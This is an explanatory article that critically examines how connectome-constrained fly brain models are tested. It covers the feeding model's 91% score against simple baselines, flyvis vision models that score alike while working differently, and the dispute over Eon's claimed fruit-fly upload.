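Each of the 164 predictions is about the result of one experiment, such as whether a cell type responds to water or whether activating it extends the proboscis. They all count equally, so the surprising result about Ir94e neurons adds no more to the score than a correct "no" for a cell type that has nothing to do with feeding.

There were many such cell types, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen of the brain's main feeding region. The team used fly lines in which light can activate one cell type at a time. They shone the light on ten flies per cell type and watched each fly for five seconds. They then activated the same cell type in the model at 50 spikes per second. Any firing of MN9 counted as a "yes" in the model, and any extension of the rostrum counted as a "yes" in the flies.

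This scoring ignores the strength of the response. A cell type that makes one fly in ten extend its rostrum counts the same as one that makes every fly do so. Weak effects are also easy to miss. If activating a cell type makes a tenth of flies respond, a test of ten flies will produce no responses, and so a "no", about 35 percent of the time.

The 164 predictions also overlap, so we can't treat them as independent trials when judging how precise the 91 percent is. The screen was a new experiment, but it included cell types such as Phantom and Usnea that the team had activated before, so in those cases it partly repeated an earlier test. The overlap also means that errors about one cell type can be counted several times. For example, the model wrongly predicts that Usnea responds to sugar, does not drive MN9, and is not required for the response to either sugar or water, which counts as four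 errors.

### The score for always answering "no effect"

In the screen, only 14 of the 106 cell types made any flies extend the rostrum. Predicting "no effect" for every cell type would therefore be correct for the other 92 (87 percent), while the model's predictions were correct for 101 (95 percent).

| Method | Correct "yes" | Wrong "yes" | Wrong "no" | Correct "no" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
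| Model, 10 spikes per second | 5 | 1 | 9 | 91 | 91% |
| Model, 50 spikes per second | 10 | 1 | 4 | 91 | 95% |
| Model, 200 spikes per second | 10 | 6 | 4 | 86 | 91% |
| Always "no effect" | 0 | 0 | 14 | 92 | 87% |

(Shiu and colleagues report five additional wrong "yes" predictions at 200 spikes per second. The table assumes that nothing else changed.)

The model's lead over the rule is eight percentage points at 50 spikes per second, and about half that at the other two rates. Shiu and colleagues report results at all three rates but do not explain why they based the main result on 50. They also do not report how fast the light made each cell type fire. Those firing rates would show which of the three is the fairest comparison.

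Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because it understates how well the model did. The model predicted that 11 cell types would extend the rostrum and was right about 10. Someone choosing 11 at random would find, on average, one or two of the 14 that do, and would find ten or more less than once in a billion attempts. Reporting the two kinds of success separately is more informative. The model found 71 percent of the cell types that extend the rostrum and correctly ruled out 99 percent of those that don't. The average of these is 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for the rule that always answers "no effect".

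Shiu and colleagues report 84 percent accuracy outside the screen, which works out to 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. Adding the 101 correct predictions from the screen gives 150 of 164, which matches the headline figure. Of those 150, 91 were correct predictions of "no" in the screen.

Always predicting "no effect" would be correct for at least 56 percent of the 164 predictions, because it is correct for 92 in the screen alone. The exact score can't be calculated from the article's text, which does not list the results of the 58 predictions outside the screen. The text does describe around twenty negative results outside the screen, such as the nine cell types that did not react to bitter. If the 58 include all of these, the rule would score about 68 percent.

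On those 58 alone, always answering "yes" would work better and be right about two thirds of the time. The model's 84 percent is well above that, which makes it the more useful of the two published figures, even though it is lower and the team already knew the results of most of the experiments behind it.

A still harder test would compare the model with a rule that uses the wiring but runs no simulation, such as counting the synapses on the shortest routes to MN9. Shiu and colleagues argue that methods based on path length are unlikely to identify the most important neurons, but they do not report a score for such a method. The JO-F neurons do show that counting only direct synapses can be misleading.

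Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes a statement about a virtual fly from the company Eon, where Shiu now works. The statement describes the earlier model as having "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". This higher figure is the screen's score, so the "motor behavior" was probably whether one segment of the proboscis moved.

### Changing the assumptions

A good score would mean little if it depended on the exact value of the free parameter. High accuracy didn't require precise values for synapse strength or for the strength of inhibition relative to excitation. When the team made each synapse 30 percent weaker or stronger and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy on the 164 predictions fell from 91 percent to 85 and 88 percent. When they changed the relative strength of inhibition by 50 percent in either direction, accuracy was 88 or 89 percent.

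The model is much more sensitive to whether glutamate is treated as excitatory or inhibitory. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release this transmitter, which can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor. Earlier experiments supported treating it as inhibitory. Making it excitatory instead stopped bitter and Ir94e neurons from suppressing MN9 in the model, which therefore no longer made its most surprising correct prediction.

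In the screen, the model wrongly predicted rostrum extension for 16 percent of the 92 inactive cell types (about 15), up from 1 percent. Even if this version had found all 14 active cell types, its accuracy would have been 86 percent, slightly below that of always answering "no effect".

The team also checked whether the model depends on the fly's particular wiring. They shuffled the connection weights and activated the sugar neurons at 100 spikes per second. MN9 responded in every simulation with the real weights and in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. They concluded that the model's predictive accuracy depends on the real weights.

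The control supports a narrower claim because it tests only the response to sugar, which was also used to set the model's free parameter, synapse strength. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, cites this control among others and argues that tuning a model on the real wiring, then applying the same settings to shuffled wiring, tends to favor the real wiring. A fairer control would choose a new synapse strength for each shuffled network.

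It would also score the shuffled networks on the 164 predictions. A network in which MN9 almost never fires would predict "no" for nearly every cell type in the screen and would probably score about 87 percent. A control could therefore look decisive for one pathway even if the real and shuffled networks differed little in overall accuracy.

Other researchers' reuse of the model gives some indication of how well its simulated results hold up. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* repeated 13 of them with a modified version that dropped every connection of fewer than five synapses and reversed the sign of 44 neurons. That version reproduced eight fully and three partly, and failed on two. One failure was probably due to the missing connections, which weakened the response to a small amount of sugar. The released model passed four of the five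 checks run on it. In the fifth, a motor neuron's firing rate dipped by about as much as it normally varies between runs.

### Why the model missed some neurons

Many of the wrong predictions have a plausible common cause. Activating Phantom, an inhibitory neuron, extends the proboscis in living flies but has no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom has strong connections to another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. In a living fly, Phantom may silence Scapula and so free the motor pathway from inhibition, but Scapula is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it has no effect.

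The team suspected that Usnea neurons release a neuropeptide, a kind of signal the model leaves out. They reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea neurons only. The flies behaved much as they did when the team silenced Usnea completely. This supports the explanation, though it doesn't identify the signal, and it shows how a wrong prediction can lead to a useful experiment.

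Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do poorly in circuits with a lot of ongoing inhibition or neuromodulation, and they warn that its precise timing may be wrong. They also doubt that its absolute firing rates are accurate and prefer to interpret large differences between conditions. But the screen uses an absolute threshold (any firing at all), which may be why its result changes with the input rate.

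### What a test of a reflex leaves out

The experiments mostly test whether the model identifies the neurons that matter for a reflex. Matching the effects of interventions is one of the stronger kinds of match, but these experiments cover few inputs and very little behavior. Each simulation lasts one second and has no body, so the proboscis never reaches food and the fly never becomes full. A model could therefore get every prediction in the screen right without having any mechanism for ending a meal.

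The experimenters also had to control how thirsty the flies were. They kept flies in a dry chamber for three hours before testing which neurons flies need to respond to water, and gave flies water before testing the Ir94e neurons. The model doesn't represent thirst, so it makes the same prediction for both groups, and its score on water reflects how well it predicts thirsty flies.

Later projects have extended the model beyond these reflexes. Eon connected it to a virtual body, and Minnick and colleagues ran its equations and settings on a map that includes the nerve cord. Testing such models requires a measure of what a simulated fly does over time. Cho released software for this, called flybench, in 2026. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) describes it as a behavioral benchmark for whole-connectome simulations.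 Flybench's controls include shuffled networks and networks that keep each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but change its partners. Modelers can use controls like these to measure how well a network without the fly's wiring does on the same test, a comparison the 91 percent figure lacks.

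## The fly vision model: many different circuits with the same score

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their model the same settings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They let the settings differ between cell types and searched for values that made the network detect motion too. Their model, flyvis, predicts how dozens of cell types respond to light, though they used no recordings of neurons to fit it.

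Fifty versions of the fly vision model, all trained with the same wiring, perform their task about equally well but in different ways. Their scores do not reliably show which versions work as the fly's visual system does.

### Training a connectome to detect motion

The fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, and behind each facet the brain repeats nearly the same column of neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues pieced together the connections among 64 cell types from several partial maps, then repeated the pattern across 721 columns. The result has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The model's neurons do not spike, and each one's voltage $V_i$ follows

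$$\tau_i\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j) + e_i$$

Light enters as $e_i$, which is zero for every neuron except the photoreceptors. The function $f$ passes on positive voltages and blocks negative ones. The effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$ depends on the synapse count $N_{ij}$, a sign $\sigma_{ij}$ of +1 or −1, and the strength of a single synapse, $\alpha_{ij}$.

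The synapse counts come from the connectome, and most of the signs come from data on the genes that each cell type uses. Training sets everything else. Neurons of the same type share a time constant $\tau$ and a resting voltage, and all connections from one type to another share one value of $\alpha$. That makes 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, or 734 free parameters, the same number as in FlyNet. (The 64 cell types have 65 sets of properties because the model splits one of them, CT1, into two compartments.)

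The wiring leaves far fewer of these values to find. A network of this size in which any neuron could connect to any other would have about 2.2 billion free parameters. If neurons of one type share their properties and connect only to nearby columns, 384,605 remain. Knowing which cell types connect reduces this to 55,185, and knowing the synapse counts reduces it to 734.

The team trained the model on 23 sequences from the computer-animated film *Sintel*, for which the true motion of every point in the image is known. The task was to predict an arrow at each point showing the speed and direction of the image's motion there. A second small network, the decoder, turned the activity of the model's neurons into arrows, and training adjusted both networks together. The decoder received only the activity at a single instant, so the model's neurons had to detect the motion. The task error is the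 average distance between the tip of the predicted arrow and the tip of the true one.

### What the trained models got right

Lappalainen and colleagues compared the models with recordings from 26 published studies, focusing on the ten models with the lowest task error. The models' agreements with the recordings count as predictions because the models were trained on films, not recordings.

Some visual neurons respond more strongly when the light gets brighter (ON neurons) and others when it gets darker (OFF neurons). Experimenters had already established whether each of 32 cell types was ON or OFF. The median prediction of the models was right for all 32 and the single best model was right for 30, while guessing would get about 16 right.

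Training contributed little to this result. With the real wiring and random parameters, the model still predicted these preferences accurately. So did the trained versions that learned other features of the wiring but kept the measured signs. The signs largely determine the preferences because each inhibitory connection along the path from the eye turns an ON response into an OFF response, or the reverse.

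Direction selectivity is a better test of training. T4 and T5 neurons are the first in this pathway to respond mainly to movement in one direction. Each type has four subtypes (a to d), one each for up, down, left and right. The trained models correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect the motion of bright edges, that T5 neurons detect the motion of dark edges, and that the neurons supplying them do not detect motion. Models with random parameters did poorly on direction, as did trained models in which all the excitatory cell types shared one set of properties and all the inhibitory types another.

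Even the best group of models got the response of one input neuron, Tm4, backward. A referee also pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* that T5 neurons in many of the models responded to bright moving edges, which real T5 neurons don't.

### Opposite preferences with almost the same error

In living flies, the subtype T4c responds to upward motion. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped their 50 models by how T4c responded to film clips and found three clusters.

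| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

Models that got T4c's direction exactly wrong had an error only 0.4 percent higher than models that got it right. The error was only about 1 percent higher when T4c did not detect direction at all.

The team traced the difference to two other neurons, Mi4 and Mi9. In the models with the correct preference, T4c receives fast excitation from neurons that view the center of its patch of the image, and slower inhibition from Mi4 neurons that view a point slightly higher. A bright edge moving up crosses the center first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. A bright edge moving down reaches Mi4's point first, so the slower inhibition arrives together with the excitation and cancels it. Mi9 neurons inhibit T4c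 from below, but they respond to darkness. In the models that prefer downward motion, Mi9 responds to light and Mi4 to darkness, so a bright edge causes inhibition from below instead of above, and the preferred direction flips.

This exchange probably has so little effect on the task error because the decoder learns along with the rest of the model. If T4c signals downward motion, the decoder can learn to interpret it that way. The task requires some neurons to signal upward motion, but it doesn't matter which.

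*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), a set of stress tests of flyvis, measured how common such mismatches are. Across all 50 models and the eight subtypes of T4 and T5, 190 of 400 preferred directions were within 45 degrees of the fly's, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Swapping the labels of subtypes a and b, which prefer opposite horizontal directions in the fly, gave the next best agreement, as we would expect if some models had exchanged the two.

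Lappalainen and colleagues suggested ranking the models by task error. Across the ensemble, models with lower error had more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their input neurons, with a correlation of 0.60. For T4c, the cluster with the lowest error is the correct one. *From Connectome to Computation* (2026), a dissertation on the same model, reports that the best-scoring clusters "typically" matched the experiments.

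The referees were less confident about this. One objected that researchers needed to know T4's real tuning to tell the realistic models from the others, and that such knowledge may be hard to get for less-studied circuits. The same referee said it was incorrect to claim that connectivity alone predicted the activity, because the modelers had also used the task and then the known tuning of T4 and T5.

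Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, tested the ranking by training new ensembles under nominally identical conditions. The new models did the task about as well as one another, but the cluster with the lowest error did not reliably match the tuning of real neurons. Small variations in the measure of performance changed the order of the clusters, which is not surprising given the gap of 0.4 percent between opposite answers. They concluded that modelers need criteria beyond task error to identify the fly's mechanism.

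Another reason to doubt the ranking is that flyvis is not especially good at the task. Dhawan compared its ten best models with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), standard image-processing networks that apply the same small filters across the whole image. On one set of film clips, the flyvis models had 6 percent less error than a rule that always predicts no motion. CNNs with as many parameters as flyvis and its decoder together had 9 percent less error than the rule, and CNNs with about a million parameters had 15 percent less. The comparison is rough because Dhawan could not establish which clips the released flyvis models had trained on. But training on the test clips would have helped flyvis, so it can't explain why the CNNs did better. If a network that doesn't resemble a fly's brain can get a better score, a good score is weak evidence that a model works like a fly's brain.

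### Same rhythm, different circuits

Neuroscientists had already seen the same problem in much smaller circuits. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a group of neurons that moves a lobster's stomach. These neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order.

The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, ranging from zero to strong enough to completely dominate the receiving neuron. They also used five or six versions of each neuron, all with realistic behavior. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

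About 20 percent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. To pass, a circuit had to be within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on each of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2 percent of all the circuits.

These circuits had very little else in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of neurons. For six of the seven synapses, they covered every strength the team had tried, including zero, meaning no synapse. Even when Prinz and colleagues selected only circuits within 10 percent of a chosen circuit on all 15 features, most of the synapses still covered the full range.

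The seventh synapse was an exception. It was weak in nearly all the circuits that passed, as it is in real lobsters. Matching behavior can therefore determine some parameters while leaving others open. Prinz and colleagues also suggested that real lobsters may differ widely in these properties while producing much the same rhythm. If so, no single set of synapse strengths is correct for all lobsters, and a modeler would have to choose an individual animal or accept a range.

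### A two-neuron example

A circuit with two unknown connections is enough to show how this happens. Suppose a sensory neuron fires $x$ times per second and excites two neurons, A and B, which both drive the same muscle. The connectome shows ten synapses onto A and ten onto B but does not give their strength. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the total strengths of the two connections, so that A fires $w_Ax$ times per second and B fires $w_Bx$ times. The drive to the muscle is

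$$y = w_Ax + w_Bx = (w_A+w_B)\,x$$

If experiments show that $y = x$ in the animal, any pair of strengths that add up to 1 will match the animal exactly for every input. Here are two such models with an input of 50 spikes per second.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths ($w_A$, $w_B$) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Firing rate of A | 40 | 10 |
| Firing rate of B | 10 | 40 |
| Drive to the muscle | 50 | 50 |
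| Drive with A silenced | 10 | 40 |

Testing more values of $x$ would never distinguish the models. We know from the wiring that both connections are excitatory, so neither strength can be negative. Each must therefore lie between 0 and 1, but that still leaves infinitely many pairs. Silencing A determines both strengths. If the drive to the muscle falls to 10, then $w_B$ is 0.2 and $w_A$ must be 0.8.

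Recording from A would work just as well, since its firing rate gives $w_A$ directly and $w_B$ follows. Recording from the sensory neuron or the muscle would add nothing, because the models predict the same activity for both.

Real neurons also have limits, so an unusual input can reveal a difference between models that ordinary inputs would not. Suppose A can't fire more than 60 times per second. With an input of 100, A in Model 1 would stop at 60 instead of reaching 80, and the total drive would be 80. In Model 2, A would fire 20 times per second, well below its limit, and the total would be 100.

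### How a few recordings can settle the question

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) presents a theory of this problem for large networks whose neurons feed back on one another. One simulated network, the teacher, stands in for the animal. A second network, the student, has the same connections as the teacher but starts with different neuron and synapse properties. Since the researchers know everything about the teacher, they can check whether the student has recovered the teacher's activity or only its behavior.

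Even with the teacher's wiring, a student could often perform the same task with different internal activity. But when the researchers also trained the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the rest of its activity came to match too. In a 2024 talk in the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar series, Beiran explained that the theory can also rank neurons by how much recording each one would help, so experimenters could decide which to record first.

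Once experimenters know that T4c prefers upward motion, they can discard the flyvis models with the wrong preference, and the remaining models also have the correct responses in Mi4 and Mi9. The same approach predicts the motion response of TmY3, a cell type in which nobody had measured it. According to the supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, the models formed four clusters for TmY3. TmY3 detected motion in two of the clusters, in different directions, and did not detect it in the other two. Only one cluster also had the correct ON and OFF preferences for all the neurons that provide input to TmY3, and in that cluster TmY3 detects bright edges moving downward or from front to back. Recording from TmY3 in living flies would test whether this way of choosing between models works for a neuron whose response was not already known.

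In the theory, the student and teacher follow the same kind of equations, so some setting of the student's parameters is exactly right. Flyvis has no such setting for a fly because it leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, among other things. A few recordings can be enough to identify the best model in the ensemble, but that model may still be wrong about the neurons nobody recorded.

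Sparse wiring may also determine neurons' responses more fully than dense wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They trained copies that had the same connections as the originals but had to learn the connection strengths. When each network had 10 percent of the possible connections, the median correlation between the responses of corresponding neurons was 0.85. With 80 percent, it was 0.38. When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases.

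This supports the team's view that sparse wiring helped flyvis succeed, but one referee disputed the comparison. In a dense network, many neurons have the same connections and could swap roles without changing how the network works, so the low correlation might only mean that the researchers had paired the wrong neurons. The referee also saw little value in the result with estimated strengths, because the training had rewarded the copies for staying close to those estimates.

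### Illusions as tests

Illusions are attractive tests because a model that makes the same unusual mistakes as a fly is more likely to share the fly's mechanism, as long as other kinds of model don't make them too. Detecting real motion correctly is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since any good motion detector does it. Dhawan tested all 50 flyvis models on two illusions that affect flies, along with 15 CNNs trained on the same task, five at each of three sizes.

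In the first illusion, reverse-phi, a striped pattern moves forward in small steps and its contrast inverts at every step, which makes flies respond as if it were moving backward. In Dhawan's version, alternate stripes stayed gray while the rest switched between dark and bright. A model counted as reversing if its output was correct for ordinary motion in at least three of four directions, and was more than 90 degrees from the true direction for the inverting pattern in at least three of four.

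Between 1 and 46 of the 50 flyvis models reversed, depending on stripe width and speed. But ordinary CNNs reversed too, so reversing is not evidence that a model works like a fly. At one width and speed, all five small CNNs and all five medium ones reversed, compared with 37 of the 50 flyvis models.

Geometry explains why such different networks make the same mistake. Suppose a pattern repeats every 30 degrees and moves forward by 4 degrees at each step. Apart from a change in overall brightness, inverting the contrast has the same effect as sliding the pattern by half its repeat length, or 15 degrees. Together, the two changes move the pattern 19 degrees forward, which looks identical to 11 degrees backward because the pattern repeats. A network that detects the smallest movement consistent with the change will report backward motion, whatever its wiring.

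The second illusion is a stationary sawtooth pattern, in which the brightness rises gradually, drops sharply and rises again. Flies that see it turn toward the lighter end of the gradual slope, and silencing T4 and T5 greatly weakens this response. Dhawan predicted in advance that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis models would detect motion in the direction flies turn, with a response at least 10 percent as strong as their response to a moving pattern, and that the direction would reverse when the pattern was reversed.

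Only 3 of the 50 models met the criterion for a pattern facing one way, 3 met it for the mirror image, and none met it for both. The typical response was between 2 and 3 percent of the response to a moving pattern. None of the CNNs met the criterion.

We can't use this test to judge whether flyvis is more like a fly than a CNN is, because both failed. But flyvis did fail to reproduce a behavior that depends on the neurons it was built to explain. Its training may partly explain this failure. Nothing moves in a stationary picture, so training a model to estimate motion accurately could remove the imbalance that misleads a fly. Dhawan considers this possible but did not test it. The simulation also used different brightness values from the fly experiments, so a closer copy of the pattern might produce a stronger illusion.

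Even where flyvis appeared to have an advantage, the advantage was smaller against larger control networks. Dhawan searched for the smallest change to a film of moving stripes that would make a model report the opposite direction. With stripes at half contrast, the change had to be 27 percent of the contrast for flyvis, 19 percent for the two larger CNNs, and 14 percent for the small CNN, which has the same number of parameters as flyvis. Someone who had tested only the small CNN as a control might have concluded that the fly's wiring makes vision twice as robust.

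Dhawan warns that none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the wiring. Activity circulates between neurons in flyvis but passes in only one direction in the CNNs. Flyvis also learns a time constant for each cell type, uses a different decoder and was trained for 250,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for the CNNs. Any of these differences could hide an effect of the wiring or be mistaken for one. Isolating the wiring's effect requires comparing flyvis with rewired versions of itself. Dhiman (2026) does this in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, as does Liu, and the section on scrambled wiring discusses both comparisons.

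### Explanations that change from model to model

Modelers also use networks like flyvis to explain how a circuit works, by removing neurons and seeing what fails. Dhawan's results show that the explanation can depend on which of the 50 models they study.

In one experiment, Dhawan silenced all the T4 and T5 neurons and checked whether each model still gave its original answer on eight clips of moving stripes. In 40 of the 50 models it did so on two clips at most. Eight models kept three or four of their answers, and two kept six. A researcher with only one of those last two models might have concluded that T4 and T5 hardly matter for seeing motion. (The decoder reads T4 and T5 directly, so silencing them also removes some of its input. The experiment can't separate this from the effect on the rest of the circuit.)

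Dhawan then looked for a small set of cell types that could keep T4 and T5 working. The search started with 21 types (the photoreceptors, the first layer of neurons after them, and T4 and T5) and added one type at a time until at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes had roughly the direction tuning they had in the complete model. This succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, after adding 3 to 15 types. Mi1 appeared in all 25 solutions, but Mi4 appeared in 17 and Mi9 in 16, even though both are central to the explanation of T4c above. The other 25 models may also contain small working circuits, since adding one type at a time can miss types that only help in combination.

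The pathway that biologists established experimentally passed the same test in only 4 of the 50 models, though it still did much better than chance. When Dhawan replaced its middle neurons with the same number of randomly chosen types, T4 and T5 almost always lost their tuning completely. The pathway's neurons therefore matter in many of the models, but most models also need others.

The result also depended on the definition of success. For six of the successful circuits, Dhawan further required that T4 and T5's responses to opposite directions differ by between half and twice the original amount. Only two of the six passed.

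Dhawan found no relation between a model's task error and either the effect of silencing T4 and T5 or the success of the search for a small circuit, so choosing the model with the best score would not have reliably identified the right explanation. Silencing the neuron TmY15 in living flies while recording from T4 and T5 might help more, because it would test an explanation that many of the models share. TmY15 lies outside the established pathway but appeared in 23 of the 25 small circuits.

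## The link between brain model and body: a worm's wiring that walks like a fly

In the fly vision model, the decoder could make up for neurons that signaled the wrong direction, because it learned to interpret whatever signals it received. A brain model in a simulated body has a similar component called the interface, a set of rules or a trained network that turns events in the world into input for the model, and the model's activity into movement. If the interface is flexible enough, a simulated animal can move realistically even when its brain model is wrong.

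This problem became a public dispute in March 2026, when a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. About two weeks later, neuroscientists responded with a simulated fly that walked realistically using a worm's wiring.

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video in which a fly walks toward food, stops to brush dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Cofounder Alexander Wissner-Gross credited the behaviors to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" in an announcement, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. On March 8, chief executive Michael Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

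Outsiders could check little at first. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published code for the brain model, which came from earlier research, but not for the link to the body, which was new. Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems explained the link in a blog post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

The virtual fly combines three published models. The brain is the one Shiu and colleagues built in 2024, and flyvis supplies the activity of the visual neurons. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates forces and contact. The whole system repeats four steps:

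1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as a forward speed. Most of them are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord.
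4. Controllers in the body turn the commands into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain model therefore influences when the fly does something, while the body's controllers determine how it moves.

| Behavior | Neurons Eon reads from the brain model | What the body's controllers supply |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forward | oDN1 | The stepping of all six legs |
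| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 | The change in stepping that turns the body |
| Grooming | Descending neurons for the antennae | The brushing movements of the forelegs |
| Eating | MN9, the proboscis motor neuron | The movement of the proboscis |

In a living fly, the nerve cord controls the details of each step. This model has no nerve cord, so Eon adapted existing NeuroMechFly controllers that had been trained to imitate walking flies. The company compares its method to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to build a virtual fly, but we can't learn anything about the brain model from the realistic steps in the video, because a constant command to go forward would make the body walk even without a brain.

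Before Eon used the body, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, had also shown it moving through a virtual environment in a closed loop, without a connectome. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes how they adjusted its legs and joints to match real flies more closely.

Vision contributed almost nothing to the behavior. Eon passes the activity that flyvis predicts into the brain model, but calls it "decorative" because it does not yet have much influence on what the fly does. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the glowing neurons in the video came from flyvis. If so, viewers were watching a brain and a body that had little to do with each other. (The foundation works on brain emulation and held a workshop on validating it in 2025, with Shiu among the participants.)

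### From a score for circuits to a score for behavior

Andregg also claimed that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but Eon has not published any measurement of the virtual fly's behavioral accuracy. The number matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu and colleagues' study, which Andregg cited in the same announcement. The model in that study had no body, so none of its predictions were about how a simulated fly walks or grooms.

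The figure probably came to be misunderstood in two steps. First, Wissner-Gross described the 2024 model as 95 percent accurate on "motor behavior", which made a test of single neurons sound like a test of movement, though the description still referred to the model without a body. Andregg then applied the overall score of 91 percent to the new fly.

*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article in The Verge, questioned the 91% figure within days. Its author, who had studied animal behavior, could not tell what the figure meant. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, pointed out that Eon's technical post did not explain it either. On December 6, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) still reported that the simulated fly walks and grooms "at 91% behavior accuracy".

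Bates wanted Eon to compare its simulated fly's behavior with real data, using clearly defined measures. For example, researchers could film living flies in an arena with the same food and dust, then compare how long they groom, how sharply they turn and how often they stop. They would need to report these measures separately from gait, because leg movements would mostly reflect the controllers, while the timing of stops, turns and grooming would depend more on the brain model.

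Andregg said the result required only the connections, their strengths estimated from synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit, and a simple model of a neuron. He concluded from this that the wiring itself holds a lot of the information. But his list omits the controllers and the rules for converting neural activity into commands, and the fly could not move without them.

### Eon's stated limits and its critics' objections

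Eon's technical post was much more careful than its executives' announcements. It said the results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does. The model has only a few senses and behaviors. It does not learn, and hunger, arousal and recent experience do not change its responses as they do in a living fly. Activity in neurons that detect an approaching object reaches escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape behavior. The company reads only a few neurons, while a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which act in groups.

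Eon also acknowledges in the post that it chose the conversion between neural activity and movement by hand and "somewhat arbitrarily." A hand-set conversion can hide an error in the brain model. Suppose a real fly walks at 20 millimeters per second when a neuron fires 40 times per second. If the same neuron in the model fires only 10 times per second, a modeler can set the conversion to 2 millimeters per spike instead of 0.5, and the virtual fly will walk at the right speed. Shiu and colleagues had warned that their model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, so an interface that converts firing rates into speeds relies on one of the model's weakest outputs.

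Critics objected to both the evidence and the word "uploaded". Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a systems neuroscience and AI lab at the University of Montreal, told The Verge that the post came late and was not enough to validate the claims. He expected a report with enough detail about the code and simulation for other scientists to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain, because the model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This is slightly overstated, since the model includes estimates of both, though they are crude and mostly unmeasured. The Verge also pointed out that the system combines data from several animals, so it is unclear which fly Eon could have uploaded.

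The objection most relevant to testing comes from the Carboncopies Foundation, which argues that a body with built-in walking and balance can turn noisy or badly timed signals into plausible steps, hiding failures in the brain model. The environment can hide them too. If the fly meets dust and then food, it may have only one sensible action at each moment. A short script that grooms when there is dust, eats when there is sugar and otherwise walks toward food could produce much the same video.

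Still, the brain model had some relevance. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. That is plausible for walking, but less so for eating. In the 2024 study, sugar almost never activated MN9 after the team shuffled the connection weights, so a fly with shuffled weights and the same hand-set rules would probably stand on its food without eating. The video offers some evidence that signals from sugar and dust reach the right output neurons, but Shiu and colleagues had already shown this much more rigorously without a body.

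Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". Andregg still defended the original claim, telling The Verge that uploading comes in degrees and that this was a minimal version with many limitations. By that standard, the 2024 brain model might already count as a partial upload. More usefully, Eon said in its post that it was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

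### Building the digital sphinx

Eon approached Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill of the University of Washington in early 2025 about a collaboration that never happened, The Transmitter reports. Brunton had also reviewed several grant applications for similar projects. Their team started building a deliberately absurd version of such a project in December 2025, and hurried to release it after Eon's video appeared.

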